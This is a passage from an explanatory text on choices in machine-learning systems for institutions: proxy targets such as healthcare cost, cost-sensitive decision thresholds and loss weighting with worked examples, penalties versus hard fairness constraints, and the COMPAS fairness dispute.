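By the usual standards, the algorithm's predictions were accurate and showed very little racial bias. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147, and white patients with that score $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Engineers usually test a model on records that they held back from training, for example by averaging the squared gap between recorded and predicted cost. This test doesn't measure the patient's need for care. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 worth of care, but the second struggles to get to the clinic and receives only $8,000 worth. A perfect cost model predicts $10,000 and $8,000, so its test error is zero, but it ranks the second patient as less needy. Making a cost model more accurate brings it closer to that wrong ranking.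 A larger test set would not help, since the extra records would come from the same billing system. As Passi and Barocas put it, when the training and test data are mislabelled in the same way, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes.

Finding the error requires a second measure of whatever the institution cares about. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and laboratory results, but even these are proxies. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the real gap may be larger than the one the study found. Diagnoses also don't show who would gain most from the programme, which may not be the neediest patient, as with the nurses' last free place.

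*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. That seems to underrate the conventional check. Cost would pass as a measure of the *use* of care. But a validity check is supposed to test whether a measure reflects the concept researchers have in mind, and comparing costs with illness does that.

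People who work with a score sometimes notice that it doesn't predict what they are looking for. An earlier version of Guo and colleagues' study (2025) describes this happening with the Allegheny County tool for screening reports of child maltreatment. Its developers measured risk by whether records showed that a child later entered foster care, or that someone reported the family again after the county had decided not to investigate. The workers who screened the reports were looking for children in immediate danger. They thought the tool was predicting something else, and they rejected its advice where they saw a conflict.

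### Drifting towards what is easy to predict

Software can now train and test a model for a new target in moments, so a team can try dozens of proxies where it once had time for one or two. The software reports each model's accuracy, but people still have to judge whether the target is relevant to the goal. To study how this affects people's choices, Guo and colleagues asked 48 students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning to act as data scientists in a university's student affairs office. One task was to find students with mental health problems during the COVID-19 pandemic, so that the office could offer them therapy. The other was to find students whose academic work had suffered, so that the office could offer them tutoring.

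For each task, participants had ten yes-or-no survey items. The mental health items ranged from "frequently feel worried about mental health" to "frequently washing hands". A target could be a single item or two items joined by "or", so there were 55 possible targets (10 single items and 45 pairs). When a participant tried a target, the software trained a model and showed its *sensitivity*, the share of positive cases the model finds. The researchers chose and arranged the items so that more relevant targets tended to be harder to predict.

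Each participant did both tasks, using a different version of the software for each. One version made no recommendations. The other three ranked the 55 targets, one by sensitivity, one by relevance, and one by a combination that put a target at the top if no other target beat it on both. A language model produced the relevance scores by comparing the wording of each target with that of the goal. These scores agreed with people's judgements about as well as people agreed with one another.

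Participants who saw the targets ranked by sensitivity chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant than those chosen by participants who saw relevance scores. More surprisingly, so did participants who received no recommendations. They tended to start with relevant targets and then move away from them as they watched the sensitivity figures. They did not seem to notice this shift, and participants in every group rated their final choice "moderately relevant" on average. One participant switched to targets with higher sensitivity and then thought of "a reason that this could be relevant".

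The participants were students, and a doctor or teacher might be better at resisting an attractive number. Guo and colleagues also built the conflict between relevance and sensitivity into the tasks (the tutoring task used the mental health data with new names), so the experiment cannot show how often such conflicts arise. Their main measure of relevance was the score that two versions of the software displayed, and participants may just have followed it. A second measure, based on participants' own judgements, gave the same overall pattern but somewhat weaker differences.

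The interviews in *Measurement as Bricolage* suggest that professionals can also drift towards targets that are easier to predict. One data scientist set out to predict complications of diabetes, found heart problems hard to predict and switched to kidney function. Kidney function was closely related to blood measurements already among the model's inputs, so it was unclear whether the model had learned anything useful. The project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist would have been stricter in a clinic. Several interviewees had a fixed minimum for accuracy but were more flexible about whether the target measured the right thing. One would go ahead only if the model scored a positive case higher than a negative one at least 70 per cent of the time.

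### Making do with the data at hand

Another of these data scientists told the interviewers that "you can't create data that don't exist". *Measurement as Bricolage* is sympathetic to this defence, and the "bricolage" of its title means making do with whatever is available. In textbook measurement, researchers define a concept, design a test for it and then collect the data, but data scientists mostly inherit data that somebody collected for another reason. Collecting more can also burden other people. A data scientist at an online tutoring company opposed giving pupils more tests because they would take time from a crowded school calendar.

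The defence applies to part of what happened at CarCorp. Its engineers could not make dealers share their decisions, and the law prevented them from getting exact credit scores. But CarCorp could have offered dealers something in return for their data, as its data scientists' request for investment implied, and it could have paid for the Experian data. The data it had therefore depended partly on what its managers had been willing to pay for.

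The defence fails for the hospital score, because the algorithm already used diagnoses as inputs and the manufacturer could test a better target with the same patients and training process. The manufacturer followed a convention in choosing cost. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it too judged them by how well they predicted costs. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, because the programmes were partly meant to save money and the most expensive patients might have benefited most. Data scientists often borrow a target in this way. One interviewee in *Measurement as Bricolage* proposed predicting whether university applicants would later have a grade average above 3.0, because other admissions projects had done so.

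A team that cannot get good data on everyone may be able to get it for a few people and check the proxy against it. The tutoring company had proper reading-test scores from only a small fraction of its schools. Its data scientist used pupils' work in an early lesson as a proxy for reading ability and compared it with those scores. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a similar idea to the choice between costs and chronic conditions, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased target. Collecting data on that many patients is a modest expense for a tool that will score millions of people.

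Sometimes no check or substitute is good enough, and the team has to stop. One data scientist in *Measurement as Bricolage* had a model that accurately predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease. The hospital wanted to use it on everyone who came to a general clinic, but the only patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor. The accuracy figures did not reflect this problem. The project had strong support and was nearly complete, but the team could not find a way round the flaw and abandoned the project. The data scientist later came across a biostatistics method designed for such data, so part of the problem was that the team did not know about it. CarCorp, by contrast, stopped only because its model could not predict the proxy. If the model had been good at finding scores above 500, the company would probably have gone ahead.

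*Measurement as Bricolage* recommends that teams set minimum standards for both validity and accuracy before they start, so that they do not quietly relax the validity standard to improve accuracy. They could still change the target as they learn more about the data. Validity is harder to enforce than accuracy because no single number shows whether a target is valid enough. A person has to judge that, preferably one who does not need the project to go ahead.

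## Setting the cost of errors: loss functions and decision thresholds

Raising the decision threshold reduces *false alarms* (healthy patients the system flags) but increases *misses* (ill patients it does not flag). The threshold and the loss function can each reflect a judgement of how bad each error is, though that judgement may come from a software default that nobody looked at.

### The threshold rule

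Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive") and c_FN the cost of a miss (a "false negative"). Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs, as well as money. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill, and suppose that correct decisions have zero cost.

If the system flags the patient, the decision is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If the system does not flag the patient, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

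(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both doesn't change it. It is 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad, and 1 per cent if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients for a serious illness and gives a follow-up test to everyone the system flags. The model estimates a 0.5 per cent risk of illness for 500 patients, 5 per cent for 300 and 20 per cent for 200. If these risks are right, 57.5 of the patients are ill on average (2.5 + 15 + 40).

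| Cost of a miss to cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Patients flagged | Cases missed, on average | False alarms, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 500 | 2.5 | 445 |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 200 | 17.5 | 160 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 | 57.5 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model and the same patients, and only the human judgement differs. Each threshold is the best one for its own ratio of losses. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 99, the total loss is 692.5 at the 1 per cent threshold and 1,892.5 at the 10 per cent threshold. If the loss for a miss is 9 instead, the 10 per cent threshold is better, with a total loss of 317.5 compared with 467.5 at the 1 per cent threshold.

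Choosing between the first two rows means deciding whether to flag the 300 patients in the middle group. Flagging them finds 15 more cases and causes 285 more false alarms, or 19 for each additional case. A doctor who would accept more than 19 needless tests to find one case should flag them. Any ratio between 19 and 199 produces the same list of 500, so a committee would not have to agree on an exact ratio. Most real models give many more distinct scores, so a small change in the ratio would usually change the list slightly.

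The rule can also be used in reverse. A threshold t implies a cost ratio of (1 − t) / t, which helps when an institution has published a threshold without its reasons. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses an American guideline for women at risk of breast cancer, which recommends annual surveillance if a woman's predicted five-year risk is below 1.7 per cent and preventive treatment if it is higher. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of that figure in the documentation. By the rule, the threshold implies that failing to give preventive treatment to a woman who needs it is about 58 times as bad as giving it to one who does not. A limit on capacity also implies a ratio. If the hospital in the example can carry out only 200 follow-up tests, it acts as if a miss were no worse than 19 false alarms, whatever its doctors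 believe.

The costs can also vary from case to case. Elkan gives illustrative figures for a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 40 per cent, a $100 payment if it is above about 15 per cent, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4 per cent. The bank can therefore be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

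### Scores that are not true probabilities

The rule depends on p being accurate. A model is *calibrated* if its scores match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 5 in every 100 patients with a score of 5 per cent are ill. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that someone who sees only calibrated scores can do no better than to treat them as the true probabilities when applying the rule.

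The rule can fail badly when scores are uncalibrated, even if the model ranks the patients perfectly. If a model reports a third of each patient's true risk, the 200 patients at highest risk get scores of 6.7 per cent, and a threshold of 10 per cent flags nobody. Engineers can correct the scores before applying the rule. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes another remedy, which is to try many thresholds on labelled records and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Both remedies require someone to have stated the costs.

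A threshold that worked when engineers set it may also stop working later. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's software for reading mammograms at two London screening services in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set the thresholds on data from 2016. The software would have recalled 11.3 per cent of women for further tests at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. The software was still about as good as before at ranking suspicious images above normal ones, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem. The team chose the new thresholds to bring recall rates closer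 to a target, which is a common method but leaves the cost of a missed cancer unstated.

So far the system has had to answer yes or no for every patient. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) adds a third option, sending the case to a person, which also has a cost. In its heart-failure example, the system clears patients with a risk below 5 per cent, flags those at 80 per cent or more and refers everyone in between. These thresholds follow if a miss costs as much as 20 reviews and a false alarm as much as five. With no reviewers, the same costs would give a single threshold of 20 per cent. The calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, but research on human oversight of algorithms gives little reason to believe this.

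### Putting the ratio into training, or applying it afterwards

Engineers can also build the cost ratio into the loss function. The usual loss for models that output probabilities is *cross-entropy*. For a patient with label y (1 if ill, 0 if healthy) and score s, it is

loss = −[y × log s + (1 − y) × log(1 − s)]

An ill patient with a score near 0 adds a very large loss, as does a healthy patient with a score near 1. *Weighted cross-entropy* multiplies the part for ill patients by a weight w:

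loss = −[w × y × log s + (1 − y) × log(1 − s)]

With w = 99, an error on an ill patient counts 99 times as much as the same error on a healthy one. The weight also changes what the scores mean. Take a large group of patients who look alike to the model and whose true risk is q. Their average loss is −[w × q × log s + (1 − q) × log(1 − s)]. Setting its derivative to zero gives wq / s = (1 − q) / (1 − s), so the score with the lowest loss is

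s = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

For a patient with a 5 per cent risk and w = 99, the score is 4.95 / (4.95 + 0.95), or about 84 per cent. A risk of 0.5 per cent gives a score of 33 per cent, and a risk of 20 per cent gives 96 per cent. If the system flags everyone who scores above 50 per cent, it selects the same 500 patients as an unweighted model with a threshold of 1 per cent.

The other method is to train the model without weights and apply the ratio afterwards, by moving the threshold or putting each score through the formula above. If the models learned perfectly, both methods would always lead to the same decisions. But a hospital that changes its mind about the ratio has to retrain a weighted model, whereas with the second method it only has to change one number. A doctor who sees a weighted score of "84 per cent" may also well mistake it for the chance that the patient is ill. If one engineer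 weights the loss and another, unaware of this, sets the threshold at 1 per cent, the system applies the ratio twice and flags all 1,000 patients.

Elkan recommended the second method in 2001. Engineers at the time often changed the mix of training records instead of the loss, and Elkan proved how to do this correctly. For example, a model that decides at 50 per cent will behave as if its threshold were 1 per cent if engineers keep only one in 99 of the healthy patients' records for training. But Elkan argued that changing the mix had little effect on two common types of model, and advised engineers to train on the data as they were and then use the costs to make decisions.

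### An experiment on chest X-rays and photographs

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns more of what matters when its loss is weighted to reflect what people care about, and found that it did not in either of their applications. Many engineers weight the loss on the reasonable assumption that it does.

Their first application used a public collection of chest X-rays with disease labels. They kept the 91,324 images that had a single label, which could be "no finding", and trained a neural network to choose among the labels. In separate experiments, they gave each of four conditions 99 times the weight of any other label. In another, they weighted every label by its rarity. The second application used a different type of network and two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They gave extra weight to the hardest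 class in each collection, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

For every choice of weights, they compared two procedures, with five training runs of each. *Weighted training* put the weights into the loss. *Later adjustment* trained the network without weights, then adjusted its predictions with a multiclass version of the formula above. They also scaled the weights so that both procedures started with the same loss.

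They judged both procedures on images held back from training, using two measures. The first was the weighted loss, which weighted training is designed to minimise. The second, *classification utility*, depends only on the final classifications, with each correct one weighted by its class. The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, later adjustment | Utility, weighted training | Utility, later adjustment |
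|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray labels, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

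Later adjustment had a lower (better) average loss than weighted training in every row. For pneumonia, the loss was 7 per cent lower. In every experiment except the one on infiltration, the worst run with later adjustment had a lower loss than the best run with weighted training.

The gains in utility were smaller. Utility rose by about 6 per cent for pneumonia, 2 per cent for a collapsed lung and 0.1 per cent for cats. It did not change, to three decimal places, for an enlarged heart or infiltration. Autor and colleagues expected this, because a better probability improves the final classification only if it changes which label is chosen. A hospital that uses only the final label might therefore notice no difference for some diseases.

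Leaving costs out of training helps only if someone adjusts for them later. When Autor and colleagues tested the unweighted network for pneumonia without any adjustment, it did worse on both measures than the network trained with weights.

### Why weighting might weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks that one loss function has to guide: learning to tell images apart, and choosing a prediction from the information the network has extracted from an image. Weighting guides the choice correctly by raising the scores for pneumonia, but it can also reduce how much the loss falls when the network learns more.

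If two patients have true risks of 30 and 70 per cent, an unweighted model that can tell them apart gives them very different scores, and its loss falls noticeably as it learns to do so. With w = 99, the best scores are about 98 and 99.6 per cent. These are so close that training pushes less strongly towards features that distinguish the two patients. If only errors on ill patients counted, the best prediction would be 100 per cent for everyone, and there would be nothing to learn from patients' features. Making all the weights larger would not help, because engineers would normally compensate by making each training step smaller.

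The account is plausible, but the experiments do not measure this weakening directly. Another possible explanation is that the weighted model is noisier, because pneumonia makes up about 0.3 per cent of the training images and a weight of 99 makes training depend heavily on those roughly 200 images. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are generally more precise. They object that, if this were the reason, the unweighted network should win even without adjustment. That objection seems weak, because a more precise estimate of the risk would still need adjusting to do well on a weighted measure. The practical advice is the same whichever explanation is right.

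The result has other limits. In earlier work on detecting pneumonia alone, a yes-or-no question like those many medical tools answer, three of the four researchers found effects in the same direction, but too small to matter much economically. The theory also allows for exceptions, because weighting can strengthen the push to learn where risks are very close to 0 or 1. Finally, the table uses each run's best result on the test images, whereas a team building a real product would have to decide when to stop training without using those images. This probably did not create later adjustment's advantage for pneumonia, since it was ahead after every pass through the training data.

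Weighting had more mixed results in other experiments. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, weighted each training example by how clear-cut it was. This reduced the cost of errors by about 15 per cent in a task on injured turkeys, but raised it by about 7 per cent in one on wild and cultivated plants. It made almost no difference in tasks on toxic comments and high blood pressure. Weighting did help on the plant photographs when the researchers retrained the whole network instead of only its last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), a mathematical study of last-layer retraining, finds that weighting helps when two classes overlap considerably and does harm when they are far apart.

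Weighting can help, but a team should have to show that it does. The sensible starting point is to train without weights, check the calibration and apply the costs afterwards. The team can then try a weighted model and compare the two on the same costs.

### When a software default sets the ratio

If nobody states a ratio, the two errors usually count equally, as they did under the squared loss. Standard learning methods aim for the fewest errors, and Elkan notes that they therefore decide at a threshold of 50 per cent. Dominitz and Manski call this threshold a convention and find it well justified only when the two errors are equally bad and the model is correctly specified. In the screening example, a system using this threshold would send all 1,000 patients home. It would be right about 94 per cent of them and miss all 57.5 who are ill.

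*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compares the costs of different thresholds, using a well-known dataset about telephone customers who may cancel their contracts. For one model, tested on 1,409 customers, the calculated cost was $311,496 at the default threshold of 0.50 and $59,300 at 0.04. Engineers often choose a threshold by the *F1 score*, which combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. That method gave a threshold of 0.38 and a cost of $213,283, which is only part of the possible saving. The 0.04 threshold had the lowest F1 score of the three. Its saving depends entirely on the costs that the researchers assumed. The lower threshold would also mean flagging about 1,045 customers instead of 289, and a company might not have the staff to deal with them all.

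The free machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a function that tunes the decision threshold to stated costs, with a worked example on bank loans. But engineers still have to know that the threshold is a choice, and they have to get the costs from someone.

Manufacturers often set the decision thresholds in their medical products. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compared one product's recommended threshold with a lower one, at which the software correctly cleared healthy breasts as often as the average human reader did. The software found 282 of 318 cancers at the recommended threshold and 293 at the lower one, while the average reader found 278. The developer had in effect decided that avoiding some false alarms was worth missing 11 more cancers. That may be the right decision for a clinic with few doctors to examine the women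 it recalls, but the developer can't know whether every clinic is in that position.

A default can also turn out to be a good setting, but testing is a better reason to use it than the fact that it came with the software. For live facial recognition, London's Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.6, which ID Tech Wire reports is the software's default. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested that setting and, according to Computer Weekly, found about one false match for every 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and no statistically significant difference between demographic groups.

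### Who should set it

Engineers can work out how many misses and false alarms each threshold would produce, but they have no special knowledge of how bad those errors are. For a medical tool, clinicians know more about the harm from errors, and patients know what a needless test or a late diagnosis would mean to them. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) gives the example of drugs to prevent heart disease. These drugs do relatively little harm, so finding people who could benefit may matter more than avoiding unnecessary treatment.

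Few people can say offhand whether a miss is 20 or 60 times as bad as a false alarm. It is easier to ask how many needless tests they would accept to find one more case, and to show them a table like the one for the 1,000 patients. If they still disagree, the engineers can report results for several ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this, with seven ratios fixed in advance, for software that decides whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of offers. In the main results, wrongly keeping a kidney in the normal order counts as twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, so the software keeps it there only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds.

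Kang and Mussmann suggest another way to set costs, based on how much the people who label the training data agree. An error on a comment counts heavily if all ten labellers call the comment toxic, but counts for little if they split six to four. This is cheaper than asking everyone the system affects, but agreement among labellers is only a proxy for harm. Kang and Mussmann warn that unanimous labellers may share a bias. Labellers may also disagree about a comment because few of them belong to the group it concerns, and the comment's low weight could then be used to excuse poor performance on that group.

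Whoever chooses the ratio must also decide whether one ratio suits everyone. Dominitz and Manski find it curious that the breast cancer threshold is the same for women of different ages and states of health, since these may affect how much harm each error does. In one of their calculations, the right thresholds for four groups of patients ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. A planner who knew every group's true risk but used a single threshold could, in the worst case, do 40 per cent worse than one who had no data. The example is extreme, but it shows that accurate predictions may not make up for a badly chosen threshold.

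The choice of threshold is most open to abuse when the people who make it are harmed by only one kind of error. British police forces search a database of more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. The police lose a lead when the system misses a match, while a false match can bring an innocent person under suspicion. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system gave more false matches for some groups, including women and Black people. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the disparity but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month.

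The lost matches mattered to the police because some may have been correct. The Home Office says that trained officers review results before anyone acts on them, and the police chiefs' documents state that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The chiefs could count the leads they lost, but they couldn't compare that number with the harm they avoided, since nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match.

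Suppliers do not reliably hold their customers to a stricter setting. Amazon advised police to act on a face match only at 99 per cent confidence. *About Face*, a chronology by the American watchdog group POGO, records that an Amazon spokesman responded to a news report of a police department using lower thresholds by speaking positively about the department's willingness to accept lower confidence in return for more leads. Amazon later went back to recommending 99 per cent. In the British case, the public cannot check the setting because the Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the system now uses.

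## Adding constraints, and what they cost

A bank can choose its target, loss function and decision threshold carefully and still approve far more applicants from one group than from another. If its managers find that unacceptable, they can add a constraint, such as a maximum difference of 5 percentage points between the two groups' approval rates. They must then decide how much profit to give up for it, and whether the engineers should forbid larger gaps or only discourage them.

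### Hard limits and penalties

Write θ for the model's parameters, L(θ) for its loss and g(θ) for the quantity the managers want to limit, here the gap in approval rates. With a *hard limit*, the engineers look for the lowest loss among the models for which

g(θ) ≤ b

where b is the largest gap the managers permit. They reject any model with a larger gap, however profitable it is. With a *penalty*, they add the gap to the loss at a fixed price c and look for the lowest total:

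L(θ) + c × g(θ)

The best model can then have a gap of any size, provided the extra profit outweighs the penalty.

In this invented example, the loss is negative profit. The bank's most profitable model earns 100 and has a gap of 10 points. The best model with a gap of 5 points earns 97, and the best model with no gap earns 90. Reducing the gap from 10 points to 5 costs 3, or 0.6 per point. Reducing it from 5 to 0 costs another 7, or 1.4 per point, because the bank has already made the cheaper changes. The table shows the profit left after penalties of different sizes.

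| Gap in approval rates | Profit | After a penalty of 0.5 per point | After a penalty of 1 per point | After a penalty of 2 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | **95** | 90 | 80 |
| 5 points | 97 | 94.5 | **92** | 87 |
| 0 points | 90 | 90 | 90 | **90** |

The smallest penalty leaves the gap at 10 points, the middle one halves it and the largest removes it. A manager who wants a gap of 5 points needs a penalty between 0.6 and 1.4, but can't know that until the engineers have trained the models.

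The software can also find the price itself. Engineers then use the form

L(θ) + λ(g(θ) − b)

in which λ, the *multiplier*, changes during training. For a manager, b is the commitment ("no more than 5 points") and λ is the price of tightening it, the profit lost if b falls by one point. If profit changes evenly between the rows of the table, λ is 0.6 for a limit of 8 points and 1.4 for a limit of 3. For a limit of 12 it is zero, because the most profitable model already complies.

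Suppose the limit b is 5 points, λ starts at 0, and after each round the software adds a tenth of the excess gap to λ. The first model has a gap of 10 points, 5 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.5. The same model is still the best at that value of λ, so λ rises again, to 1. Now the model with a gap of 5 points is the best, and λ stops changing because there is no excess. Real systems adjust the model and λ together in a single training run, and λ falls again if the gap drops below the limit. If somebody fixed λ in advance, b would have no effect, because λb would be the same for every model and could not change which one was best.

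### What a fixed penalty can miss

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that engineers use fixed penalties too readily for requirements that are meant to be non-negotiable. One objection is that finding the right penalty takes trial and error. In an example where the goal is a neural network that keeps only half of its parameters, finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a method with an adjustable multiplier can reach the target in one.

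Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalties, the largest about a million times the smallest. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more. When they used the same 20 numbers to set how fast the multiplier adjusts, 15 reached the target, with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked. The experiment therefore shows that the multiplier is much easier to set, which matters when each attempt uses a lot of resources.

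Sometimes no penalty selects the best model that meets the limit. If the model with a gap of 5 points in the lending example earned 94 instead of 97, closing the first five points of the gap would cost 1.2 per point and closing the last five only 0.8. Any penalty below 1 would then select the model with a gap of 10 points, and any penalty above 1 would select the model with no gap. No penalty would select the middle model, although it is the most profitable one that meets a limit of 5 points. The loss functions of neural networks can have this shape, and engineers usually can't tell in advance whether theirs does. A basic multiplier can also fail here by swinging between the extremes, so engineers have to damp its movements.

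For managers, the most important difference between a penalty and a limit is probably how easily other people can notice a change. Lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.5 looks like routine tuning, but in the original lending example it doubles the gap. Raising the limit from 5 points to 10 has the same effect, and anyone who reads the specification will notice it. Ramirez and colleagues add that an auditor can check the model against a stated limit but not against a penalty, which sets no level for the model to meet.

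The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends penalties as a good way to meet constraints approximately, and says that in practice they are much more robust than trying to meet constraints exactly. Ramirez and colleagues accept that constrained training can be unstable and that a penalty is suitable when the limit is only a preference. Neither method guarantees that a limit met on the training data will hold for new people, as Amsterdam found in its live pilot of Smart Check.

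Engineers can apply some limits, such as the 50 places in the hospital's programme, after training. Where that isn't possible, managers should first say whether the limit is a requirement or a preference. They often leave this to the engineers, who find a penalty easiest to add. A limit set by law is a requirement, and a bank may not exceed it just because it would be profitable.

### Limits that cannot all be met

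A bank or court may want to impose several limits at once, and some combinations are impossible. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The proof rests on an identity that holds for any group of people and any threshold:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The terms are:

- p, the *base rate*: the share of the group who reoffend.
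- PPV, the *positive predictive value*: of the people labelled high risk, the share who reoffend.
- TPR, the *true-positive rate*: of the people who reoffend, the share labelled high risk.
- FPR, the *false-positive rate*: of the people who do not reoffend, the share labelled high risk.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value and a true-positive rate of 0.8 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent. Its false-positive rate is then 20 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second.

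| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, labelled high risk (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone labelled high risk, if 80% of labels are right | 500 | 200 |
| People wrongly labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool finds the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label in group A as in group B.

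A court that wants equal false-positive rates has to give up something else. If it keeps the PPV at 0.8 and lowers group A's false-positive rate to 5 per cent, the tool can find only 20 per cent of that group's reoffenders. If it keeps the TPR at 0.8 and lets group B's false-positive rate rise to 20 per cent, the tool wrongly labels 160 people in group B high-risk, and only half of that group's high-risk labels are correct. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the high-risk label is never wrong. Otherwise, no model can equalise the PPV, TPR and false-positive rate across both groups. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that keeps growing is often a sign that a limit cannot be met.

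### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, was biased against Black defendants. It analysed people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, they were about half as likely to have been rated low risk.

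Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that among people rated high risk, about the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended. Flores and colleagues found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova checked these findings on 6,150 defendants in ProPublica's data and found that both sides' figures were broadly right.

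The two sets of findings are compatible because the base rates differed. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of white defendants. With these base rates, and with PPV and TPR equal across the groups, the identity gives a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual disparity was larger because the tool also labelled a larger share of Black reoffenders high risk. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at the higher cut-off preferred by some critics, who thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low.

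There is a good argument for each measure. The argument for ProPublica's concerns people who would not have reoffended but may be detained anyway. Chouldechova calculates the effect of giving everyone labelled high risk a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. If the label added ten months, those in group A would serve a month and a half more on average than those in group B, without having done anything more to deserve it.

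Northpointe's measure concerns what a risk label means to the judge, who has to act before anyone knows who will reoffend. If "high risk" meant an 80 per cent chance of reoffending for one group and a 50 per cent chance for the other, the judge would have to take race into account to read the label correctly. A judge who ignored race would treat people with quite different risks alike.

The identity doesn't determine which argument is right, so someone has to choose, and the choice should depend on what the label is used for. When the label leads to detention, a false positive does serious harm, and the case for ProPublica's measure seems stronger. Other courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A false positive there may mean some unneeded support, so false negatives matter more. Chouldechova thinks the measure in the lending example, equal approval rates, can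 suit hiring or admissions but is hard to justify when predicting reoffending.

The recorded base rates may also be wrong. If the police are more likely to catch Black people who reoffend, the recorded difference between the groups is larger than the real one. The identity would still hold for the records, but equal recorded PPVs would not mean that the label was equally reliable for both groups.

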